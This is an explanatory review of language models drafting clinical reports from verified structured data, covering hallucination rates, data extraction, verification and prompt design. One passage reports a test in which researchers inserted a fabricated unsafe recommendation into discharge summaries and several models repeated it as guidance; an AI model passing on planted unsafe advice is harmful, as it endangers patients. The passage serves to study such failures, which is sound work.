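# Clinical reports written by language models from verified structured data: what it does to hallucination, and the limits of zero-shot prompting

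## What the method is and the problem it addresses

In a clinical report, a clinician records what an examination, a consultation or a hospital stay showed, so that colleagues can act on it. Radiologists usually divide their reports into "Findings", which describes what the images show, and a shorter "Impression", which interprets them. A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay for the doctor who takes over afterwards. Clinicians spend much of their working day on such documents, and some hospitals now use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write the first draft.

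Many of these systems give the model free text, either a transcript of the consultation or the notes in the patient's record. The model then has to find the relevant facts, deal with contradictions between notes and write the report in a single step. A narrower method separates these tasks. Software or staff first extract the relevant facts as structured variables, which are named fields with values of a fixed type, such as "ejection fraction, 38%". A qualified person checks each value for the patient concerned, which makes it a verified variable. The model then writes the report from the verified variables alone, under an instruction to base every statement on them. This requirement is usually called grounding.

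Systems that write prose from tables existed before language models. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of 113 studies, uses the term data-to-text generation for systems that turn non-linguistic input into text, and notes that early text generators relied on templates and rules. A template system can print only the sentences its programmers wrote, with values inserted into the gaps. It adds no findings, but its prose is stiff and its programmers have to anticipate every combination of values. A language model writes better prose and doesn't need every combination planned in advance, but it can add a finding that isn't in the table.

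### An example record

Consider an invented record of a heart ultrasound, or echocardiogram, with five fields.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction | 38% | Share of the blood in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, that leaves it with each beat. In healthy hearts it is above roughly 50%. |
| Left ventricular diameter | 62 mm | Inner width of that chamber when full. The usual upper limits are about 58 mm for men and 52 mm for women, so this ventricle is enlarged. |
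| Mitral regurgitation | Moderate | Backward leak through the valve between the left atrium and the left ventricle, on a scale of mild, moderate and severe. |
| Pericardial effusion | Not recorded | Fluid in the sac around the heart. Nobody entered a value. |
| Earlier study | None supplied | A previous ultrasound of the same patient, for comparison. |

The two empty fields need as much care as the three full ones. "Not recorded" does not mean "absent", because the examiner may have seen no fluid, seen some and forgotten to enter it, or never looked. Without an earlier study, it is also impossible to tell from this record whether the ventricle has been 62 mm wide for years or has enlarged recently.

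### Why fluent text can contain invented facts

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* explains that at each step the model predicts the most probable continuation of the text so far. The model then adds a token and predicts again from the longer text until the report is complete.

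If a model is given the record above and the half-sentence "The ejection fraction is", it is likely to continue with 38%, because that number is in the input. A few sentences later, it is also likely to write "There is no pericardial effusion", because ultrasound reports very often include that sentence at that point. The model produces both by the same kind of calculation, which does not itself distinguish a value from the input from a phrase that is common in such reports, and the two look alike in the text.

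Randomness is not the main cause of hallucination. Users can set a model's "temperature" to zero, so that it practically always picks the most likely token. The two studies of GPT-4 with the best-known error rates, both from 2025, used this setting and still found invented content. In one of them, software had removed identifying details from the emergency-department notes and left blanks, and the most common hallucination was GPT-4 filling a blank with something plausible, such as "headache".

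### Unsupported by the input, or false of the patient

A hallucination is a statement in the report that the supplied input does not support, whether or not it is true of the patient. An omission is a fact in the input that should be in the report but is missing. Faithfulness means that the report agrees with its input.

These definitions deliberately leave out the patient's actual condition. In a report on the example record, the sentence "There is no pericardial effusion" is a hallucination even if it is true, because nothing in the record supports it. If the real ejection fraction was 58% but somebody typed 38% into the record, a report that gives 38% is faithful to the record, although the figure is wrong.

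That second case is a practical danger. HIT Consultant (2026) describes a test in which researchers, including Eyal Klang of the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, inserted single fabricated recommendations into real hospital discharge summaries and ran nine leading models on them. One altered note gave unsafe advice, telling a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk for the symptoms. HIT Consultant reports that several models repeated the advice as ordinary medical guidance. This was not hallucination by the definition above, because the advice was in the input. Asking a model to stay faithful to its input does not protect against errors in that input, so the method checks the data before the report is written.

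The opposite case, a statement that is unsupported but probably true, is common in human writing. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* compared summaries of cancer research and measured a hallucination rate of 40.6% in plain-language summaries by human experts, against 9.6% in scientific summaries by a model. The two sets came from different collections, so the rates don't show whether people or models hallucinate more. The experts' rate is probably high because they added background to help lay readers, and a strict comparison with the source counts that background as unsupported.

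Researchers disagree about how strict the comparison should be. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) objects that many studies apply literal grounding criteria and so make no allowance for the inferences that belong to clinical reasoning. The example record contains "62 mm" but not the word "enlarged", so a literal checker would flag "enlarged" even though a cardiologist would readily write it. The objection is sound for consultation notes, where drawing conclusions is a large part of the work. When the input is a table, a fairly simple solution is to include the thresholds along with the values, so that a reviewer can trace "enlarged" to the input. Another advantage of the input-based definition is that anyone with the table and the report can apply it, whereas judging whether a statement is true may require another scan.

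### How often it happens when models write from notes

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. A range that wide is hard to interpret without knowing how each study counted hallucinations.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 random visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. For each visit, GPT-4 wrote a discharge summary from the doctor's note, which was about 800 words long. The prompt ended with the instruction "Do not include any additional information not present in the note." Two resident doctors compared each summary with its note. They found at least one hallucination in 42% of the summaries, at least one clinically relevant omission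 in 47% and an inaccuracy in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors.

Many of the hallucinations behind the 42% figure were of two kinds. Of the 48 that the reviewers described, 15 were the filled-in blanks, which an ordinary hospital note would not prompt. Another large group was unrecorded follow-up advice, such as appointments with specialists or warnings about when to come back, much of which suited the patient's condition. When Williams and colleagues set aside the blanks and the advice, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. The hallucinations also had a low average potential for harm, 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 7. But the most dangerous error in the set was a filled-in blank, which said that a patient with migraine had vertigo "likely due to a stroke".

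*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), usually known as CREOLA after the platform built for the study, reports 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Each used 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations, most of them mock consultations, and doctors compared every sentence of the resulting notes with the transcript. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%). The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts, and their best results came from prompts they had tuned over repeated rounds on a small set of consultations.

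The two studies differ on whether hallucinations or omissions are worse. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinations but only 17% of omissions as major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. In the San Francisco study, omissions scored as slightly more harmful on average, probably in large part because the harmless follow-up advice lowered the average for hallucinations.

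Both teams used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. More recently, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a commercial summarizing tool in daily use inside the Epic electronic health record. Their study covered the seven hospitals of the Mount Sinai system and was posted on medRxiv in 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 "atomic content units", each a single claim, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. When users regenerated a summary, the second version had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

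The 12% figure counts the clinical facts that a detector flagged, so Yesil Science goes too far in concluding that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight. The researchers had validated the detector against physicians on five summaries with 295 units, and the two disagreed on about 3% of the units. Assuming those summaries were typical, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, or nearer 15% if all were misses. Five summaries are weak evidence for either estimate. Other detectors can do much worse. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a human audit confirmed only about half of an automated verifier's flags. That study covered question answering, a different task, but it is a reason to treat 12% as a rough figure.

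### Why the percentages cannot be compared

At first sight a rate of 1.47% looks nearly thirty times better than one of 42%. The first is a share of sentences, however, and the second a share of whole documents. Suppose that every sentence has the same probability *p* of containing a hallucination and that the sentences are independent of one another. The probability that a report of *n* sentences contains at least one is then

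1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. The notes in CREOLA averaged 29 sentences, for which the formula gives 35%.

The 26% estimate assumes that hallucinations occur independently, which is not quite true. In one CREOLA experiment, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, and the 25 resulting notes contained 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations. When errors cluster like this, more reports have none and the others have more, so 26% is probably too high. The expected number of hallucinated sentences in a 20-sentence report is 0.29 either way.

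Counting per document puts the three studies on something closer to a common footing. The last column below follows from their published counts.

| What the model wrote | Headline rate | What the rate counts | Hallucinations per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency summaries, San Francisco | 42% | Summaries with at least one | 0.48 |
| Consultation notes, CREOLA | 1.47% | Sentences | 0.42 |
| Whole-record summaries, Mount Sinai | 11.79% | Small claims flagged by software | About 7 |

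The studies whose headline rates differ most have similar numbers of flagged claims per document. The product with the middle rate, 12%, has by far the most. Part of that gap may be real, and part comes from dividing the text into smaller units and having software judge them. Counting per note also changes the comparison between omissions and hallucinations. In CREOLA, the omission rate is a little more than twice the hallucination rate (3.45% against 1.47%), but the two percentages have different denominators. There were 3.8 omissions per note, about nine for every hallucination.

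Studies also define hallucination differently. Williams and colleagues counted a statement that contradicts the note as an inaccuracy and kept "hallucination" for content with no counterpart in the note, whereas CREOLA included contradictions among its hallucinations. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, reports another 47%, but this is the share of surveyed staff who had noticed any hallucination during the trial. *CuraView* (2026), which proposes a system for detecting hallucinations in discharge summaries, argues that error rates from different clinical tasks are not directly comparable and that errors per document are a better measure of risk than a rate per sentence. The per-document figure is surely more useful to a clinician about to sign a report.

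### How often physicians make the same errors

A model's error rate means little without knowing how people do on the same task. The best comparison is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), also from San Francisco. Twenty-two attending physicians read two narratives of each of 100 hospital stays, one by the patient's physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They rated the two about equally for quality and had no clear preference. The model's narratives averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' 1.82, and the difference came from omissions and inaccuracies. Hallucinations were about equally common, at 0.23 per narrative for the model and 0.31 for the physicians, a difference that could be due to chance.

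Physicians also write things that the record does not support. Some of these will be mistakes, but others may be true, because a doctor who has treated the patient knows things that nobody wrote down, and a reviewer who has only the notes must count them as unsupported. Similarly, when Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same transcripts as the model, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. In the discharge study, the potential for harm per error was the same for physicians and the model, but reviewers judged the model's narratives as a whole somewhat more harmful (0.84 against 0.36 out of 7), which is consistent with each narrative containing more errors.

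Later systems may well do better. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week pilot from August 2025 in which 11 hospital physicians received a drafted discharge summary for each of their patients every morning. The physicians reported some omissions and inaccuracies, but hallucinations were rare, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Feedback from busy users is weaker evidence than a sentence-by-sentence comparison, though, because people correct less when the prose is polished. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that in a pilot at NYU Langone Health, resident doctors edited a smaller share of the text in AI drafts than in physician-written summaries, yet the senior physicians who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI ones.

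### From record to report

Writing from verified variables is meant to reduce the work of both the model and the reviewer. First, software or a person extracts the values from images, measurements or notes. A qualified person then checks each value against its source and corrects any errors. The model receives the variables, including any gaps, and writes the report. Finally, a clinician checks the draft against the variables, amends it and signs it. In the example, the reviewer has to check the text against five fields, whereas a reviewer in San Francisco had an 800-word note and one at Mount Sinai would have had the entire record. The model no longer has to choose among conflicting notes, but it still writes by predicting the next token, so the sentence about the pericardial effusion is still a likely output.

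How closely the model keeps to its input depends partly on the examples its developers or users can give it. In zero-shot prompting, they give it instructions and the input, with no example of a finished report and no further training. The San Francisco emergency study used zero-shot prompting, with a prompt of a few sentences. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of examples to the prompt, each pairing an input with its finished report. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on many such pairs, which changes the model itself.

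The last two need reference reports, also called gold-standard reports, which qualified clinicians write on the same cases. Evaluation usually needs them too. Of the 113 studies that Lyu and colleagues reviewed, 74 used ROUGE, a score that measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the generated text. A hospital that wants a new kind of report, or its own format, may have thousands of ultrasound records like the one above but no finished reports to go with them. It can still write a zero-shot prompt immediately, but it has no examples to add to the prompt and no reference reports for computing a ROUGE score.

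## How the variables are extracted and checked

A faithful report repeats every error in its table, so the values have to be right before the model writes it. People can type the values in, software can measure them on images, a classifier can assign them as labels, or a language model can extract them from existing text. Each source has its own typical errors, and whoever checks the values needs to know which to expect.

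### The four sources

With direct entry, a clinician or data manager reads the chart or the scanner's screen and types each value into a form. Van de Sanden, Nielen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a nationwide clinical quality registry*, measured the errors in the Dutch registry of surgery for esophageal and stomach cancer by comparing 27 variables for 180 patients with the hospitals' own records. Of the 4,860 values, 75 (1.54%) were wrong or missing. Copying errors accounted for 27% of these, values that were in the patient's record but had not reached the registry for 21%, and misunderstood definitions for 19%. The score for a patient's fitness for surgery was wrong in 9.4% of cases, whereas the date of surgery was always right.

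Measurement software takes images or video and returns numbers. To measure ejection fraction, for example, it identifies the view, traces the inner border of the left ventricle and calculates the volumes. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026), a review of such software for heart ultrasound, describes a blinded randomized trial in which cardiologists corrected initial estimates of ejection fraction. They changed 16.8% of the software's estimates by more than 5%, compared with 27.2% of the sonographers'. The software's main weakness is poor images. The trial excluded about 7% of the screened studies because of poor images, and in another study, of handheld scanners, the software could report an ejection fraction for only 61% of scans. When commercial programs measured the same 116 people, their results differed significantly for 6 of 10 measurements, although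 the differences were no larger than those between human readers. So if the ventricle in the example record measures 62 mm this year and 65 mm next year, the reason may be that the hospital changed its software.

A classifier also takes an image, but it returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "effusion" or "nodule". A threshold then turns each probability into a yes or a no. A classifier can raise false alarms and miss findings, and it cannot report anything that is not on its list. Its accuracy can also depend on who made the image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Depending on the operator, the software's advice on whether to take a biopsy was right for between two (40%) and all five (100%) of the patients.

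Language models can extract values from existing free-text reports and notes to fill in a form. Researchers have studied this source in the most detail, and the results vary widely by type of form field.

### How accurately language models fill in a record

The broadest comparison, *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models on about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. Hospitals can run these open-weight models on their own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. The reports covered six use cases, ranging from liver tumors to dementia. The researchers scored each variable from 0 to 1 against human annotations and averaged the scores. The best combination of model and prompt reached 0.95 for liver tumors but only 0.70 for Dutch reports on soft-tissue tumors.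 Size mattered little above about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Small models averaged 0.77 and the largest 0.78. The type of field mattered far more. In the melanoma reports, the best combination scored 0.98 on the amount of tumor in the lymph node and 0.30 on "report revision".

Spaanderman and colleagues conclude that the models perform comparably to expert annotators, because the models' scores were close to the agreement between annotators (0.81 against 0.76 for melanoma, for example). This comparison favors the models, because the researchers scored each model against the annotators' agreed answer but scored the annotators against each other. Two people who make separate mistakes will agree with each other less often than either agrees with the right answer.

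Mouheb, Pomp and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, avoided this problem on what appears to be nearly the same collection of Dutch dementia reports. They tested Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, on 947 reports and 24 clinical variables. For 100 of the reports, they compared the answers of the model and two trained medical students with the agreed answer. The model matched the students on standard rating scales, with 100% on the Fazekas score, which grades damage to the brain's white matter from 0 to 3. But it was significantly worse than both students on 3 variables and worse than at least one of them on 11. It counted infarcts (areas of tissue that have died for lack of blood) correctly in 66% of reports, compared with 87% and 86% for the students. The comparison somewhat favors the students, because their own answers went into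 the agreed one.

Counts became more accurate when Mouheb and colleagues added three old reports with their completed forms to the prompt, choosing the reports that shared the most words with the new one. Accuracy on the full collection rose from 66% to 81% for infarcts and from 80% to 92% for microbleeds. A hospital can produce such examples by filling in forms for reports it already has, even if it has no reference reports of the kind it wants to generate.

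The largest study, *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, 2026), describes software that chose among 150 templates and filled them in for 2.1 million German radiology reports, with no human involved. Five resident radiologists then corrected a sample of 920 reports. They found content that the original report did not support in 1.0% of the radiography reports and 1.5% of the CT reports, and they left 88.7% of the 24,638 fields unchanged.

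Those results cover only reports for which the residents judged the template appropriate. On a separate random sample, the software picked the best set of templates for 74.4% of reports, but for only 29.7% of those that described several body regions. Most errors within templates were omissions. Among the 100 records that differed most from the corrected version, the main problem was incomplete transcription in 63 and hallucination in 4. Puttkammer and colleagues argue that omissions are easier to manage because an empty field is easier to notice than an invented value. This applies only to fields left entirely empty, because a half-filled field looks complete.

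*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) found that models and people made quite different errors when filling in a 185-field form from 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. The best of three models got 86.0% of the fields right and a research assistant 98.4%, or about 26 wrong fields per report against 3. The model did well on dates (97%) and numbers (93%) but worse on free text (80%) and categories (77%), where it had to handle negations and match varied terms to fixed options. These figures do not average to 86%, since 157 of the fields are categories, so they must have been counted differently. The assistant rarely misunderstood the medicine. A typical error was to read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but fail to split them across the three fields provided.

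Simple software rules can catch many such errors, so Li and colleagues propose checking dates and numbers automatically and having people review the fields that need interpretation. They also found that the best model's accuracy fell below 65% on a few reports, mostly ones with an unusual layout or many negated findings. A reviewer used to occasional errors could easily underestimate how many such a report contains.

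The models in these four studies were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones would probably make fewer errors. The accuracy gap between fields a model can copy and fields it must interpret will likely shrink more slowly, because even human annotators disagree about many of the fields that require interpretation.

### From single fields to whole records

Errors per field add up over a record, just as hallucinations per sentence add up over a report. By the same formula, which assumes independent errors, a record of 20 fields with 98% accuracy per field has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of being fully correct, so about a third of reports would be based on a record with at least one wrong value. With 99.5% accuracy per field, 90% of records would be fully correct. For the Dutch cancer registry, which has 27 fields and an error rate of 1.54%, the formula gives 66%.

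The data from Puttkammer and colleagues allow a check on the assumption of independence:

| | Radiography | CT |
|---|---|---|
| Average fields per record | 19 | 36 |
| Fields that the residents left unchanged | 83.7% | 92.0% |
| Records with no changes, by the formula | 3% | 5% |
| Records with no changes, observed | 7.6% | 25.6% |

The formula is too pessimistic, especially for CT, because errors cluster here too and the records vary in length. Still, the residents accepted 92% of the fields but changed at least one field in about three quarters of the CT records. Many of these changes may have been small, since any edit to a field counted as a change.

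Suppose that 2% of values are wrong and that a checker corrects three out of four errors without introducing new ones. The error rate falls to 0.5% and, by the same arithmetic, the share of fully correct 20-field records rises from 67% to 90%.

### Designing the record

A well-designed record prevents some errors and makes others easier to find. Each field needs a definition precise enough that two people would apply it the same way. In the Dutch registry, many errors in "days in intensive care" arose because staff counted only the first stay, and the registry has since rewritten its instructions. A numeric field also needs a unit, because a bare "6.2" could be a ventricle measured in centimeters or a typing error in millimeters.

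A list of permitted values lets software reject impossible entries. Mouheb and colleagues' program marked any Fazekas score outside the scale, such as a 5, as invalid. Puttkammer and colleagues also restricted the model's output as it was generated, so that every record followed its template. These measures guarantee the form of an answer but do little to ensure that its content is correct. For example, limiting ejection fraction to 0 to 100% would not catch a 38 that should have been a 58.

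For a field like the empty pericardial effusion in the example record, the designer should provide at least three codes besides "present":

| Code | Meaning | What the report can state |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The examiner looked and saw no fluid. | "No pericardial effusion." |
| Not assessed | Nobody looked, or the images were too poor. | "Pericardium not assessed." |
| Not recorded | There is no entry, and nobody knows whether the examiner looked. | Only that the record has no entry. |

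Research databases often merge the codes for "not detected" and "not recorded". Li and colleagues' protocol used both 0 and NA for either meaning, so they scored the two as the same. A model that confused a normal finding with a missing one would therefore have lost no marks. This may be acceptable in a database for statistics, but a report written from it could state that a patient has no lesion when nobody had checked for one.

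Llama 3.1 had low accuracy on infarct counts in the Dutch brain reports, mostly because it confused reports that gave a count with reports that gave none. When both the model and the annotators gave a number, the numbers were almost always the same, with an average difference of 0.08.

"Not recorded" can also mean "not recorded yet". The Dutch registry has a field for whether the surgeon removed the whole tumor. All 12 errors in that field were entries of "9 = missing" for patients whose pathology report stated that the margins were clear, possibly because staff had filled in the form before the pathology report arrived. If each entry had a date, the software could request an update before the model writes the report.

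Finally, the record should include where each value came from. For a typed value, this means who typed it and when. For a measurement, it includes the software and its version. For a value taken from text, the original passage is the most useful source to record. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, had their model return a quotation and the note number with every value, so that a reviewer could open the note at the right place with one click.

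Provenance is harder to provide for images. Heo and colleagues distinguish an explanation from something that a clinician can check. A cardiologist can check an ejection fraction by seeing whether the traced border of the ventricle follows the wall. A heat map doesn't allow this check, because it shows only which parts of the image most influenced the output. A model that goes directly from pixels to a diagnosis produces nothing comparable to the traced border for a clinician to check.

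### Validated values and verified values

Researchers validate an algorithm by running it once on a test set with known answers and measuring how often it is right. This gives an error rate but, unlike verification, does not identify the patients whose values are wrong.

In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a model processed the records of 1,734 patients with breast cancer, and the researchers validated the results on a stratified sample of 50. This design is reasonable for a research database but would be a weak basis for 1,734 individual reports. Even if all 50 records had been perfect, nearly 6% of the rest could still plausibly contain a fault.

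Papers often blur the distinction by calling validated data "reliable" or "verified". Van de Sanden and colleagues describe the Dutch registry as "robust and reliable" because of the low error rate in their sample. That is true for comparing hospitals, since a few wrong values hardly change an average. They also call a comparison of the registry with billing codes "automated verification". The comparison flagged 8.0% of values, but only 41% of the 75 flags that hospital staff investigated were real errors. Billing data covered only 10 of the 40 variables that the registry's board wanted to check, and did not cover surgical complications. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that official documents on AI software that drafts consultation notes also lack a consistent definition of verification, although they treat it as the central safeguard.

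The difference matters most when a language model writes the report, because the prose doesn't show how the values were obtained. Heo and colleagues advise laboratories to use language models, for now, only for structured drafting from verified measurements.

### IHRAS, a system without a checking step

*IHRAS* (Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends unchecked classifier output to a language model. A neural network estimates the probability of 14 conditions from a chest X-ray. Other software finds the part of the image that most influenced the result and gives its anatomical name. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, then receives the findings, their probabilities, the region and the patient's age and sex, and is instructed to base the report only on them.

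Three out of four of the classifier's positive labels were false alarms (precision 0.25), and it missed nearly half of the conditions that were present (recall 0.53). The reference labels came from the original radiology reports, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those labels, but this is unlikely to explain most of them. Other classifiers tested on the same public images had similar scores.

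Rodrigues and colleagues print two of the resulting reports. One is for an 81-year-old woman in whom the classifier had correctly identified a hernia but wrongly identified a mass. The report describes the mass as "possibly present" and recommends further imaging, which is faithful to the input but could lead to an unnecessary CT scan. The other report, for a healthy patient, states that there are no bone lesions. None of the 14 labels concerns bone, so this is a hallucination, like the unsupported "no pericardial effusion" in the ultrasound example.

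Rodrigues and colleagues used a second language model as a judge to compare each report with the classifier's output. It gave an average faithfulness score of 0.99 out of 1 and a hallucination score of 0.00 for every report it assessed. These scores cannot show that the system is safe for clinical use, because a false mass that appeared in both the classifier's output and the report counted as agreement. The researchers take the scores as evidence of "capabilities for safe clinical deployment", though they acknowledge that a model judge has limited clinical validity.

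Even simple checks would have caught some errors in the dataset, such as recorded ages of more than 400 years. Rodrigues and colleagues left these entries in because age did not affect the diagnosis and appeared in the report only for information. A clinician will notice that an age of 400 is wrong, but not that 57 was entered instead of 75.

### Withholding uncertain values

Selective prediction is a compromise between accepting all of a classifier's output and checking all of it. The software withholds its most uncertain answers and passes them to a person. Alshamlan (2026) tested this on 1,000 brain images in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*. The program withheld an answer if the classifier's confidence was too low or its probabilities were spread too evenly over the possible answers.

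The classifier made 34 errors. The program withheld 18 answers, 12 of them wrong, so a person reviewing those 18 images would have found an error in two out of three. Withholding them lowered the error rate from 3.40% across all 1,000 answers to 2.24% across the remaining 982. The other 22 errors passed through because the classifier was confident in those answers. Alshamlan tested only one pair of thresholds and did not document which data they came from, so the study is best read as an illustration.

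The method also requires a classifier that can tell the categories apart. Another program in the same study graded brain tumors as high or low with 74.0% accuracy, which is lower than the 79.5% it would have scored by answering "high" every time.

When variables are extracted from text, agreement between several models can serve as a measure of confidence. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, had four leading models extract 22 variables from 91 research articles on brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 45.6% of the items. Of these unanimous answers, 14.2% did not match the experts' answer exactly, and 4.7% differed from it in meaning as well as wording. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so four matching answers are weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

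Sanlier and colleagues estimate that reviewers would do 59% less work if they accepted unanimous answers and quickly checked those on which three models agreed. The estimate assumes that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full one. It also depends on the type of variable, since unanimous answers matched the experts' in 96.6% of cases for simple variables but 38.1% for complex ones. Patient records may give different results from published articles, but the same approach could help a hospital decide where to spend its reviewers' time.

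A withheld value that nobody resolves still belongs in the record, as "not assessed". An empty field, or worse a "no", would make the language model more likely to report a normal finding.

### What checking costs

In the Dutch registry, a physician took an average of seven minutes per patient to check 27 variables against the hospital record, or about 16 seconds per variable. At that rate, checking a record with 20 fields would take about five minutes. In a busy ultrasound department, this could cancel out much of the time that automatic drafting saves, unless the person who makes the measurements also confirms them during the examination.

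Correcting values extracted by a model is faster than extracting them by hand. Neuse and colleagues had four clinicians fill in a research database on inflammatory bowel disease. Each clinician extracted the values by hand for 10 patients and reviewed a model's values for 10. With the model, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes, and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. Neuse and colleagues suggest that people searching by hand, typically through nearly 300 notes per patient, may stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention. A single clinician prepared the answers used to judge accuracy, so the accuracy figures are less certain than the time savings.

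The interface in that study did not show values the model had missed, so the reviewer had nothing to correct. In an earlier test, the model had found none of the recorded values for three of the variables. A reviewer who looks only at the filled fields can confirm every value on the screen and still approve an incomplete record, so verification has to include the fields marked "not recorded".

### Do checkers accept too much?

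Faster checking helps only if people still notice errors, and a prefilled value may influence their judgment. The clearest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

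These figures probably overstate the problem for a table of measurements, because comparing "62 mm" with the number on a scanner's screen doesn't require the judgment that choosing a mammogram category does. The risk is greater for fields such as the severity of a valve leak, where the checker has to interpret the images again. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no study has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live ultrasound scanning.

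People can also benefit from suggestions overall while accepting some bad ones. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted the software's answer in 79.2% of the cases where it differed from their own. Across 1,300 assessments, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. However, the software in that study was usually correct, and accepting answers as readily from a classifier like the one in IHRAS would do far more harm.

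The design of the checking screen may affect how carefully clinicians review the extracted values. The tool in *EndoExtract* (2026) directs reviewers of endometriosis reports to the fields that need interpretation and highlights the supporting text, but it does not yet prevent skimming. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a system at a German university hospital that requires clinicians to look at the source of every value, and warns that a "frictionless interface invites uncritical acceptance". *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the software's result and the final decision, which lets a hospital count how often a correct value became a wrong one.

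## How the model is held to the variables when it writes

Once a qualified person has checked the record, the language model has to turn it into prose without adding to it. The simplest method is to ask for this in the prompt. Developers who want more certainty can have software insert the values, limit the words the model can choose, or avoid free writing altogether.

### Writing the prompt

A typical prompt gives the model a role, the record, the sections that the report needs, a rule to use only the supplied facts and a rule for missing fields. For the example ultrasound record, it could be as short as this:

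> You are a cardiologist writing the findings of a heart ultrasound.
>
> Record: ejection fraction 38% (normal: above 50%); left ventricular diameter 62 mm (upper limit: 58 mm for men, 52 mm for women); mitral regurgitation moderate (scale: mild, moderate, severe); pericardial effusion not recorded; no earlier study supplied.
>
> Write one or two sentences under each of these headings: Left ventricle, Mitral valve, Pericardium, Comparison.
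>
> Use only the facts in the record. Do not mention any other structure, measurement or change over time.
>
> If a field is "not recorded", write that the record has no entry. Do not call the finding absent or normal.

An acceptable report would be:

> The left ventricle is enlarged, with a diameter of 62 mm, and its ejection fraction is reduced, at 38%. There is moderate mitral regurgitation. The record has no entry for pericardial effusion and does not include an earlier study for comparison.

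The normal limits in the prompt give the model a basis for writing "enlarged" or "reduced". The headings follow the fields closely because a heading such as "Valves" would encourage the model to write about the aortic valve, for which the record has no field.

Published prompts are longer, such as the one in *BTReport* (Heras Rivera and Chen, 2026) for MRI reports on brain tumors. Software measures the tumor and its surroundings, and a language model writes the "Findings" section from the results, which no person checks first. The prompt assigns the model the role of a radiologist, includes findings from real reports as a style guide, and specifies two required subsections and 10 to 20 findings. It forbids mentioning any structure or measurement that is not in the record, or any type of scan that the software did not use.

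Some of the rules could themselves cause errors. One requires the model to describe a shift of the brain's midline of less than 5 mm as no shift but still give the measurement, so a report can follow the rule and contradict itself. Another requires a comment on the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled chambers, including any compression by the tumor, even though compression was the least reliable variable. The software's value for it agreed with the radiologist's report in only 52% to 56% of cases, depending on the program that outlined the tumor.

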